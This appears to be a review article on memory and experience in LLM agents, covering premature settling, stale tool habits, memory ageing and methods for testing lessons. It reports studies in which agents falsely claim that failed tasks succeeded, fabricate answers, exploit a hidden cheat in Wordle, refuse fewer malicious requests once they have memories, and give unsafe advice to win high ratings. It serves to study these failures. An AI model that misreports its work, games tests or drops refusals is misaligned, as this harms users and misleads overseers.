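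That second difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also picked these players for their high peaks, which makes new personal bests more likely. One of the six kinds of agent had no memory between episodes, so it could not build on a setback. People also stop exploring. In a game about inferring how a machine works, the two best players made dozens of test moves in the early episodes and none in the last.

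*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of a difference between language models and people. In the study, 175 people and several models repeatedly chose one of six potions to brew and guessed its recipe. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people at this stage because they tended to repeat easy potions they had already solved. Their scores then dropped in a surprise test of all six recipes, while people's success rate rose from 40% when choosing their own potions to 64% on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception among the models and learned nearly every recipe. Nobody had told the players about the test, so repeating a solved potion was a sensible way to succeed at the task as they knew it.

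### One failed fusion becomes a ban

An agent can also stop searching because it decides, on little evidence, that the alternatives do not work. In the Learn2Play game GemForge, players fuse ingredients into more valuable gems. One EvoTest agent running on Opus 5 tried a single fusion of two gems, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. Its prompt for the fifth episode then included a rule never to fuse second- or third-tier gems, which excluded combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked.

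Over five episodes, the agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791. It had already reached 83 in the third and fourth episodes, so the ban in the fifth cannot explain how it first got stuck, although the ban does make escape less likely. Li and colleagues warn that this case does not show that summarizing experience caused the overall differences between memory methods.

Another Opus 5 agent, in OpenCode, also decided to "never combine tier-3 gems" after one failed fusion. It treated its recipe list as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426. The agent was doing well by ordinary standards, so it had little reason to question the rule.

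### Predicting the result before the test

Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *CALIMEM*) found the same kind of overgeneralization in agents that run experiments. Their agent chooses half of a data set, trains a fixed machine-learning model on it, sees the score and tries again, for 15 rounds in total. It stores its results and the conclusions it draws from them in memory.

In one cell-type labelling task, the agent was already using a confidence-based filter when it added rebalancing, which changes how much of the data comes from each cell type. The score fell from 0.860 to 0.853, and the agent concluded that rebalancing does not help. The test showed only that rebalancing did not help in combination with that filter, but the agent read its conclusion before every later decision and did not return to the idea.

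CaliMem requires the agent to predict the score ŷ before each test, and to state which evidence and claims support the prediction and what result would count against them. After the test, the agent compares the actual score y with both the prediction and the best score so far, y*:

r = y − ŷ

Δ = y − y*

In the rebalancing example, the agent expects the score to rise by 0.01 to 0.870. The result is 0.853, so Δ is −0.007 and r is −0.017. The agent goes back to its previous policy because Δ is negative, and it learns from r that its understanding was wrong. It then looks for a reason, suspects the filter, and leaves rebalancing open for another attempt.

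This example is partly constructed, because Hanze Li and colleagues adapted a different run to the same move. They also acknowledge that each score comes from a single training run and is noisy. A drop of 0.007 might be only noise, in which case blaming the filter would also be wrong.

CaliMem's overall results are more convincing. It beat the basic agent, which has no persistent memory and mostly reacts to its latest result, in 47 of 48 comparisons. Memory alone raised the score by 0.44 points on tests with protein data and 1.71 points on tests with single-cell data. Predictions alone lowered the protein score by 0.09 points and raised the single-cell score by 0.54. Together, memory and predictions raised the scores by 0.98 and 3.36 points. The memory therefore helped despite its overly broad conclusions, and adding predictions roughly doubled the benefit. Predictions cannot help with a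 strategy the agent never thinks of testing, which is the problem APEX's map addresses.

### When settling is the right choice

Sticking to a good routine is often efficient, and the maze example shows when. Suppose the agent needs 20 free attempts on average to find the 80-point route, and that free attempts, including successful ones, earn 15 points on average. Those 20 attempts earn 300 points, while the old route would have earned 800, so the agent loses 500 points by searching. The new route then earns 40 extra points per episode, which makes up the loss in 12.5 episodes. If a free attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the agent loses 2,500 points and needs 62.5 episodes after the search to recover them. An agent with ten episodes left should keep its routine in either case. So should an agent whose routine is already the best available, but the agent does not know whether a better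 route exists.

The planet experiment also provides evidence of settling. When one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, the best possible strategy would have earned about 75 rewards in 100 choices. With suitable settings, all three models earned between 72 and 75, although they rarely checked the other planet again. But the better planet was always X, the one the models already tended to choose first, so Wang, Ward and Zhang did not test what happens when that preference is wrong.

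*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested this more directly by giving the options meaningful names. Informative names made models explore less, which improved their results when the names pointed to the better options and severely harmed them when the names pointed to the worse ones.

The value of exploration depends on how well it is done. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a test in which models first explored an environment freely and a fixed agent then used what they had found. Poor exploration could make that agent do worse than if it had started the task directly.

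The best evidence in favor of settling on one idea comes from *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which compared agents with people in ten machine-learning competitions. Both started with varied ideas and then refined one of them, and their scores rose as they did so. Agents narrowed their search faster. Changes in a solution's novelty had almost no correlation with changes in its score, ranging from −0.11 for people to 0.06 for one of the agents. However, this analysis compares each solution only with the one just before it. A new idea often scores poorly until someone has refined it, so the correlation could be near zero even if exploration leads to better scores later.

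In one run from the same study, settling on an early approach clearly failed. A GPT-5 agent classifying diseases of cassava leaves found an unusual approach early on and kept refining it, although its accuracy stayed the same for six consecutive attempts. By then, it had little to lose by trying something else. A simple rule to resume exploring after several attempts without improvement could catch such cases, but it would not help the maze agent if its designer regarded 40 points as a success.

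Developers can also build variety into what the agent reads. *MetaShare* (2026) points out that an agent with a memory of known failures can still concentrate on a few high-scoring strategies. If most recent gains came from editing prompts, a search for the best past strategies will return several versions of the same edit. MetaShare therefore first selects at most one strategy of each type, such as one change to the tools and one to the memory, then fills the remaining space with the highest-scoring strategies left.

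Tests should also give the agent without memory more than one chance. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hippo* that developers should compare memory systems with plain retries under a similar budget. In their WebArena tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, AWM and ReasoningBank scored 64.0% and 64.4%, about the same as the 64.2% without memory. In the maze, the Reflexion agent would rank above the agent without memory on average score, but below it on the best result in 20 attempts.

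## Habits reused where they no longer fit

Even a mediocre routine gives an agent consistent results until the situation changes, such as when a tool gets a new version, the next level of a game reverses a control, or a dangerous request resembles earlier harmless ones. The agent's memory of what worked before can then be accurate but unsuitable for the current task. Checking a run before storing it cannot prevent this, because the run was good when the agent stored it.

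### An update that nobody announces

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, studied what happens when an agent repeats its earlier use of a tool after a change has made that use wrong. They built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. The calendar's field for the people invited to an event is named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. In the task list, the highest priority is 1 in one version and 4 in the other.

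The changes don't trigger error messages. If an agent sends the new calendar a list of "attendees", the service accepts the request but stores an event without participants. The agent can discover this by reading the event back, and it can search the current documentation at any time. Real software has similar problems. In the documentation of the to-do app Todoist and in two programs that connect agents to it, priority 1 is the highest in some places and priority 4 is the highest in others.

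In each trial, the agent first completed one task and then received a similar one in the same conversation. The first task had to succeed, so the agent's experience was always correct when it gained it. With valid experience, both tasks used the same version of the service. With out-of-date experience, the version changed in between. A third group had no earlier task. The table shows average success on the final task for six models:

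| Type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number changes its meaning, and the documentation gives only its range | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| A number changes its meaning, and the documentation explains it | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| A field or value changes, and only the documentation shows it | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| A field or value changes, and the tool's definition also shows it | 100% | 100% | 49% |

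In the first row, agents without experience had to guess what a number meant. Each version was current in half of the trials, so a fixed guess was right about half the time, and some agents also checked the result and corrected it. Agents with experience knew what the numbers meant because the user had explained it in the first task. After a change, their first attempt was always wrong, and they recovered in 23% of trials. The initial error was hardly careless, since only the stored result could have revealed the change.

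The failures in the other rows are harder to excuse because the agent could have found the correct answer with one search. In the last row, the agent already had the answer. One model noticed that the tool's current definition no longer listed the field for an event's duration, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before.

Xu and colleagues conclude that out-of-date experience is worse than no experience. This is true in these tests, but keeping experience can still raise an agent's overall success rate if the share of its tasks that come after a change, s, is small enough. In the first row, an experienced agent's success rate is 100% − 77% × s, which is higher than the 63% for agents without experience as long as s is below 48%. In the second row, the break-even point is 21%. In the last two rows, agents without experience already succeed every time, so experience can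 save them work but cannot raise their success rate.

Xu and colleagues preregistered most of the tests with complete documentation, and all their directional predictions held. They did not preregister the tests in the first row, which produced the most striking result.

### Experienced agents stop checking

When only the documentation showed the right field, agents without experience searched it in every trial before making a change, while agents with out-of-date experience did so in 1% of trials. In the other three settings, the rate was between 25% and 70% without experience and at most 6% with out-of-date experience. Agents with valid experience also rarely looked anything up, and they referred to the earlier task about as often as agents with out-of-date experience. Nothing in the agents' behaviour suggested that they could tell whether their experience was still valid.

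An agent could still recover by reading back what the service had stored. Among runs that started with the old usage despite complete documentation and a typed tool definition (one that lists its fields and their types), 94 of the 97 that read back the result succeeded, and 183 of the 184 that skipped this check failed.

The models differed greatly in this habit, so the averages describe few of them well. These are the results by model when the documentation gave only the range of a number:

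| Model | No experience | Out-of-date experience | Read back the result after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85% | 40% | 55% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 43% | 2% | 20% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 52% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Inkling | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six models almost never recovered, while Qwen3.8-Flash nearly always did. The study included no Claude or GPT models, so it is unclear how often the strongest models would check.

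Agents with out-of-date experience reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs when the documentation was complete, and in 405 of 438 when it was incomplete. Their mistake was more understandable than that of the agents Advani studied, because the service had returned a message accepting the request. But a memory store that relies on the agent's own reports would still record each of these failures as another success for the old method. Xu and colleagues' trials were too short to test this.

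The study found that more experience made agents more rigid. Their success rate after a change was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. With ten earlier tasks, no agent searched the documentation first.

### Notes, scripts and retrieved memories

In those tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation. To test memory that lasts between sessions, Xu and colleagues made the final task depend on something from the earlier one. The user might first introduce two people as "my review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel. The agent either had the earlier conversation, a memory file it had written, the three most relevant entries from that file, or a reusable script together with its notes:

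| Form of memory | No earlier task | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 7% | 99% | 72% |
| Three retrieved entries | 10% | 96% | 76% |
| Script and notes | 3% | 91% | 61% |

Every form of memory led to failures after a change, but performance dropped about half as much with a memory file as with the full conversation. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, and some of their notes left out the old field or value. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that lessons transfer to different tasks better than full trajectories do.

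Out-of-date memory was also much better than none here, because agents without it did not know who was on the panel. With out-of-date memory, an agent's first attempt included the right information at least 95% of the time and usually failed because of how the agent entered it. Deleting the whole memory after an update would therefore remove facts that were still correct.

### Announcing the change or checking the result

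Xu and colleagues then tried several ways to help agents with out-of-date experience:

| Addition | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation | Model calls per task (complete documentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50% | – | 3.9 |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – | 4.0 |
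| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 |
| The service returns what it has stored | 79% | – | 4.6 |

Telling agents about the update barely helped. Instructing them to read the documentation worked almost perfectly when the instruction was next to the request, but when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), agents did worse than those with no instruction. With the instruction in the system prompt, 98% of agents followed it in the first task and only 4% in the final one. Their first search also left the old documentation in the conversation, which may be why they did worse. When the documentation was incomplete, reading it hardly helped.

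Checking the result worked in both settings, but when the documentation was incomplete, it took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent with valid experience. Having the service return the stored record took fewer calls but was less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent did not try again even though the record it received showed the mistake.

### Why histories written by researchers hide the problem

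Studies of memory often give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the agent's own first task with one they wrote, in which the agent made the same correct call. In one version, the agent in the written task also read back the stored result before finishing.

After that history, agents succeeded in 88% of tasks despite the change, compared with 46% after their own earlier task. They copied the check as well as the call, and 84% read back their result, up from 30%. A study that used such a history would have found a loss of 11 percentage points instead of 54.

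The missing check does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers removed the check from the handwritten history, only 17% of agents read back their result, fewer than after their own task, but the success rate was still 58%. Something else in the agents' own history made them more likely to repeat the old call.

Xu and colleagues note that the agents' behaviour resembles the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved several problems with one method keep using it even when a simpler one is available. They do not claim that the mechanism is the same, and they have not established why agents stop checking. Their results do fit experience-following, the tendency to reproduce what a similar stored run did.

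### Tools that report their failures

A service could avoid silent failures by rejecting requests with unknown fields. Xu and colleagues did not test this, but *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) shows that a failure message may not be enough. Agents scheduled meetings with three groups of five tools. All the tools did the same thing, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without warning, and calls to the other groups returned only a failure message.

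Each session began with one change, after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye continued the same saved session in three ways: the current group kept working, the earlier group started working again, or a group that had never worked took over. The table shows the share of turns in which the agent completed the task over the next 25 turns:

| Model | Current group keeps working | Earlier group works again | New group works |
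|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models struggled most when they had to find a group that had never worked before. In one session, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept using the first group through both changes. It noted that its calls had failed, took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead, drafted the email and finished. It repeated this over the next 25 turns, changing only the names and dates.

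GPT-5.5 did better because it called tools from several groups. Doing so lowers the score on Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent can therefore complete nearly every task and still score poorly.

Only some of the failures came from habit. DeepSeek and Gemini had mostly settled on the second group before the new one took over, and when they then failed to choose the working group, they nearly always went back to the second. MiMo had rarely settled on the second group, so its problem was forming a new routine rather than giving up an old one.

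Ye also added an instruction to reuse whatever had just worked and switch groups after a failure. With it, GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models improved little. Changing the error message to make clear that the tool was temporarily unavailable did not help GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek in a small test.

The agents in this test had no memory store, only the full history of the session. The results therefore show that a habit can persist despite visible failures, but not whether stored notes would strengthen or weaken it.

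### A control that reverses on the next level

Agents correct an outdated belief more easily when every action shows its effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, each divided into levels. In one game, the player moves two markers that mirror each other. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* reports that the action that brought the markers together on level 4 moved them apart on level 5 and together again on level 6.

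In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 reused the direction from level 4 on level 5, where it was wrong. In two runs, the agent then rewrote its script so that it had to supply the direction each time, and on level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third, it only replaced the stored value, so it got the direction wrong again on level 6 and had to change it back.

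The agent's notes never improved in the same way. In all three runs, the agent recorded the direction as a fact about each level and the reversal as a correction, but it did not note that the direction had to be tested on every new level. In another game, it described the player correctly in its notes, switched to a wrong description, and later returned to the first one. It left both descriptions in the file and marked neither as withdrawn. The agent could resolve such contradictions because it also had a complete log of the game.

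The paper calls values carried over like this the agent's most damaging error, but they did little harm to the strongest model. The run with the weaker repair cleared all 183 levels and had the highest efficiency score of the seven runs, 99.95%. This shows that an outdated belief can do little damage when the next screen reveals the mistake. It does not show that the weaker repair was just as good, because the runs used different prompts and settings.

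An agent can also hard-code a value that was previously adjustable. In a run with a smaller Qwen model, a script for level 2 of another game took the step length as an input. When the agent rewrote the script for level 3, it hard-coded that length.

### Refusing fewer harmful requests

A habit of completing tasks can be wrong for harmful requests even if it is right for ordinary ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with a coding agent that writes strategies based on its past runs. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, practised on 50 software problems for three rounds. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the memory built up during practice.

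Without memory, the model refused all but one of the requests (99.4%). With memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share in which it produced harmful code that the test counted as a success rose from 0.6% (1 request) to 20.6% (33 requests). In the remaining 40 cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

The memory came from the agent's own work, but the comparison is flawed because the prompts with and without memory also differed in their instructions. The prompt with memory included instructions to learn from past successes and use their strategies to complete the current task. The prompt without memory was a single sentence that described the model as a helpful coding assistant. Unlike Suzgun and colleagues, the researchers did not test the longer instructions with an empty memory, so some of the drop may come from the instructions.

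Telling the agent that its memories were for reference only, and that it had to decide independently, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. The agent solved 60% of 50 software problems with or without this warning, compared with 46% before it had any memory.

Memory may also make agents more likely to invent results. When the researchers gave two models 30 tasks with broken tools, one model fabricated 19 answers without memories of earlier plans and 22 with them. The other fabricated 18 without them and 21 with them, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

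### Shortcuts that earned high ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of user ratings in memory. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model six past interactions and a new request. In one customer service case, refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explaining a policy only 2% of the time. A customer then asked about the exchange policy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the latest order.

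In the medical example, patients had praised reassurance and complained about unnecessary trips to hospital. When a user reported being shot in the chest, the same model recommended rest and deep breathing, on the grounds that sending people to the emergency room had a success rate of only 1%.

None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the memory. With it, human judges counted the following unsafe responses in one of the three runs:

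| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Shao and colleagues write that leading models, including GPT-5, took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. The average across models fits that claim, but GPT-5 took them in 13 of the 40 cases here, or about 33%. The models were most careful in finance, where some requests were openly criminal, such as one about stealing from a grandmother's retirement account.

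All the histories in these 40 cases were handcrafted, including the success rates. The test therefore shows what models do with a badly biased memory, but not how often an agent would build one. The prompts also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and told the model to use its memory to guide its decisions, so a model that pursued high ratings was partly following its instructions. Treating memories as reference material lowered the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%.

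The researchers also let a biased memory develop in a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the agent and the customer. The agent's answers to ten test questions stayed about equally safe until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

This suggests that one rewarded mistake can start a bad habit, but the result comes from a single run with an artificial customer. It is also unclear how that customer assigned ratings. The only rating instructions printed in the paper are about a drone, and under them the customer gives a high score only if the seller lies about what the drone can do.

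### Later tests with experience the agents gained themselves

Later work relied less on invented histories. *Hack-Verifiable Environments (2026)* reports a test in which agents played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, and kept their memory from game to game. The environment contained a hidden way to get the solution. Three of the five models eventually used it, often only after several games, and an agent that had used it once almost always did so again. However, agents that cheat once may already be more inclined to cheat, so showing that memory caused the repetition would require erasing the agent's memory after the first cheat.

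*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of whether harmless experience makes agents less safe. Seven models built memories from ordinary web and household tasks, using AWM or ReasoningBank, and then received harmful requests. With AWM, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On the browser benchmark BrowserART, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

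For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the memories from ReasoningBank with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the average shares of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Benchmark | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

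The longer prompt therefore cannot explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the memories, which focus on carrying out tasks and contain little about when to refuse. But some agents may have been trying to comply even without the memories, which only made them better at it. On the household benchmark, between 18% and 39% of the responses that turned unsafe, depending on the model, did so mainly because the memory helped the agent format its actions correctly.

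Zhao and colleagues then added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agent's memory. Records of carrying out such tasks made GPT-4o less safe over time, while records of refusing them largely prevented the increase in harmful actions. But an agent can also apply a refusal where it does not fit, and GPT-4o completed fewer harmless tasks with refusals in memory.

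## Detecting a declining memory and finding the faulty part

Researchers running a benchmark know the right answer to every task, so they can see when an agent's memory is getting worse. People who use an agent for real work mostly see its replies and perhaps an overall success rate, and both can look fine while the memory declines.

An overall rate can hide large losses on some tasks, which is why Lee and colleagues measure Gain and Regression separately. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that repairs small programs. In one experiment, the model wrote a rule about boundaries, such as whether a range includes its endpoints. With this rule in every prompt, the agent's score rose by 40 points on boundary tasks but fell by 46 points on another kind of task and by 12 to 23 points on three more. The average over all nine kinds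 fell by only 6 points. The agent's own reports don't reliably reveal such losses, because agents often claim success after failing, as Advani found.

The harm can also appear long after the mistake that caused it. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) follow a simulated assistant whose user mentions being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. GPT-4o mini, which writes the assistant's notebook, mistakenly records the brand as a store. At session 8, the assistant still answers correctly when the user asks for their favourite cosmetics brand. By session 12, the notebook also has a note that a neighbour likes MoonAura cosmetics. It is the only note containing the word "cosmetics", and the assistant now answers "MoonAura". The MoonAura note is true, so checking it would not reveal the error in the earlier note.

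### Four kinds of ageing

Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, AgingBench, simulates an assistant's conversations with one user over 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. The user states lasting facts in the first eight sessions, and later sessions add similar facts about other people. Some other details, such as the user's coworking space, keep changing. The assistant answers the same questions at ten points, and a program checks the answers. The benchmark tests memory for facts, so its figures do not measure how quickly lessons decline.

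| Kind of ageing | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | The model drops facts when it writes or rewrites the memory | Share of facts missing from memory at session 50 |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Drop in accuracy on facts that are still in memory |
| Revision | The agent uses an outdated value after a change | Share of changed details for which it gives another version |
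| Maintenance | A change to the system causes the memory to lose facts | Extra facts lost after a new model takes over the memory, compared with a run without the switch |

These are the losses for six of the ten memory systems with GPT-6 Luna, in percentage points:

| Memory | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full record | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
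| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no memory system is best on all four measures. This is true, but with Claude Haiku 5.5 the notebook lost only 1, 3, 4 and 0 points on them. At session 50, the assistant answered 92% of the fact questions correctly with the notebook, 97% when it read the whole history and 69% when it searched the full record. The trade-off may therefore shrink as models improve.

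The two summary systems were also at a disadvantage because, unlike the notebook, they had a length limit. Their summaries could contain only about 2% as many words as the history they covered, and if the model exceeded this limit twice, a program cut off the end. GPT-6 Luna's summary kept the line about VelvetEssence until session 30, but by then the line had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. It disappeared over the next five sessions, when the program cut the end off every version.

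Upgrading the model can damage a memory too. When maintaining a memory that combines the latest session with a summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 took over Haiku 4.5's memory at session 30, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than in the control run. An operator who tested only the new model's general ability would not expect this loss.

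Some questions remained hard even with the full history in the model's prompt. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna how often a detail had changed, its accuracy fell from 92% with six versions to 6% with 30. It still named the current version 83% of the time. They suggest storing such information in an explicit structure and updating it as changes happen.

Direct questions also make memory look better than it is in use. Agents did worse when they had to draft an email to "my gym" than when the user asked for the gym's name. Most failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information.

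### Telling a writing fault from a retrieval fault

AgingBench locates a fault by replacing one part of the system at a time and asking the same question again. Let A₁ be the agent's normal accuracy. For A₂, a perfect search gives the model every item in the agent's own store that contains the right answer or a competing one, without marking which is right. For A₃, the model receives the corresponding passages from the original conversations. Then

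retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose an agent scores 60% normally, 75% with perfect search and 98% with the original passages. Of the 40 points lost, 15 come from retrieving memories, 23 from writing them and 2 from using the information. Systems that put their whole memory in the prompt have no search to replace. For these, Zhu and colleagues check whether the answer is still in the memory text.

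In one case, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while another person's app works with StarlingBank. Six of seven memory systems led GPT-6 Luna to wrongly answer "StarlingBank". Three of the six gave the right answer with perfect search, while the other three needed the original passages. One of those three, Mem0, had stored that the user asked where ZephyrBank was based, but nothing that connected the bank to PennyTrack, so better search would not have helped.

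The method probably underestimates errors in use. When GPT-6 Luna saw only the relevant passages, it failed at most 3% of the time at session 50. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the same passages into what the model normally saw, the error rate rose to 20% for Mem0 and 14% for the memory with the latest session and a summary. The three-step calculation counts these extra errors as retrieval or writing errors, although some of them occur because the model has trouble picking out the right evidence.

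The tests also require the correct answer and the passage where the user gave it. An operator could prepare tests for a few important facts and run them regularly, but could not diagnose every failure this way.

### A warning sign that did not work

A warning sign in the memory itself would not require known answers. One candidate is semantic density. As an agent stores more of its own experience, its entries may become so alike that it struggles to retrieve the right one. The measure is the average similarity between all pairs of entries:

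ρ = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here n is the number of entries and eᵢ is the embedding of entry i. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* tested this idea on 805 saved memories released by Dylan Zhang and colleagues, covering 13 memory methods and six benchmark settings. The study selected ρ and 13 other statistics before examining the accuracy data. For each run, it compared the point where a statistic began to change in the expected direction with the point where accuracy began to fall. A useful warning sign has to change first, but in the seven runs where both points could be located for ρ, its median lead was zero.

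The average distance from each entry to its nearest neighbour did better, changing a median of 50 tasks before accuracy in 18 runs, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In a second analysis, the researchers checked whether the statistics changed before the checkpoint that followed the agent's best score. Several measures of local crowding did, but the number of stored entries changed just as early as nearest-neighbour distance. This analysis is also weaker evidence, because a drop from the best score can be noise.

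The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether accuracy would soon fall below the no-memory baseline. On memory methods absent from the training data, a classifier using similarity statistics reached an AUROC of 0.650 (random guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.663 for one using only the number of entries.

The classifiers did even worse on the streams of 5,000 crafting tasks, which were not in their training data. They raised an alarm in 57% of decisions about size-limited memories that had not collapsed, but in only 18% of decisions about the memory that had outgrown the model's input limit and was completely useless.

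This last test is not an entirely fair measure of the classifiers, because the memory failed due to its length, and similarity between entries had nothing to do with it. Some false alarms may also have been correct, because the classifiers predicted a fall below the no-memory baseline, while the researchers counted any memory without a sudden collapse as healthy. The main test had between 7 and 18 usable runs for the two leading candidates, so it could have missed a modest effect. The token count did predict the failure. A straight line through the first two checkpoints put the overflow at task 2,055, and it happened at about task 2,100.

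An average over all pairs may be too coarse. A store of 100 entries has 4,950 pairs, so two nearly identical lessons barely change ρ, even if they compete for the same task. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, found that the relationship between memories mattered more than their number. In travel-planning tasks, they added as many as eight memories to a store while keeping the question and the right answer fixed. Harmless additions had little effect, but repeated records of an old preference, or memories that directly contradicted the new one, made the agent much less likely to follow the new preference. Sometimes the search missed the new preference, and sometimes the model received it but still followed the old one. To find these faults, a developer has to check what the agent retrieves for a particular task.

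### Replaying the decision behind a lesson

Developers can also test a lesson before the agent stores it. Anchor, a system described in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), returns to the decision behind the lesson and checks whether the lesson would have changed it.

After each run, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as good or bad, and writes a lesson about it. Anchor then restores the exact text that the model saw at that moment and calculates how likely the model is to choose each available action, once without the lesson and once with it. It does not carry out any action. If P and P′ are the two sets of probabilities and P̄ is their average, the size of the change is

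M = ½ D(P ‖ P̄) + ½ D(P′ ‖ P̄), where D(P ‖ P̄) = Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/P̄(a)]

M is 0 if the lesson changes nothing and at most 1 bit.

Anchor stores a lesson about a bad decision only if the lesson produces a change, M, of at least 0.12 bits and either lowers the probability of the bad action by at least 10 percentage points or makes a different action the most likely one. Suppose an agent put a potato on the table before heating it, and a lesson lowers the probability of this mistake from 80% to 30%. With only two possible actions, M is about 0.19 bits, so Anchor stores the lesson.

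A lesson about a good decision must change the agent's choice by at least 0.05 bits, make the good action the most likely one, and raise its probability by at least 4 percentage points. These requirements exclude most advice the agent would follow anyway. For example, raising a good action from 90% to 99% changes the choice by only 0.03 bits.

Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues examined in ALFWorld had almost no effect on the choice, and some pushed it in the wrong direction. The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B performed on held-out ALFWorld tasks with different tests for storing lessons:

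| Lessons stored | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All | 73.4% |
| Those that changed the choice enough | 74.9% |
| Those that passed both tests, from good decisions only | 86.8% |
| Those that passed both tests, from bad decisions only | 83.8% |
| All that passed both tests | 96.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement over storing everything came from checking the direction of the change. Anchor also stored 41% fewer lessons. On WebShop, it scored 73.5, compared with 62.7 for ReasoningBank and 46.0 without memory. The table has no uncertainty estimates, and its 402 test tasks are probably ALFWorld's usual 134 tasks counted three times, but a 23-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

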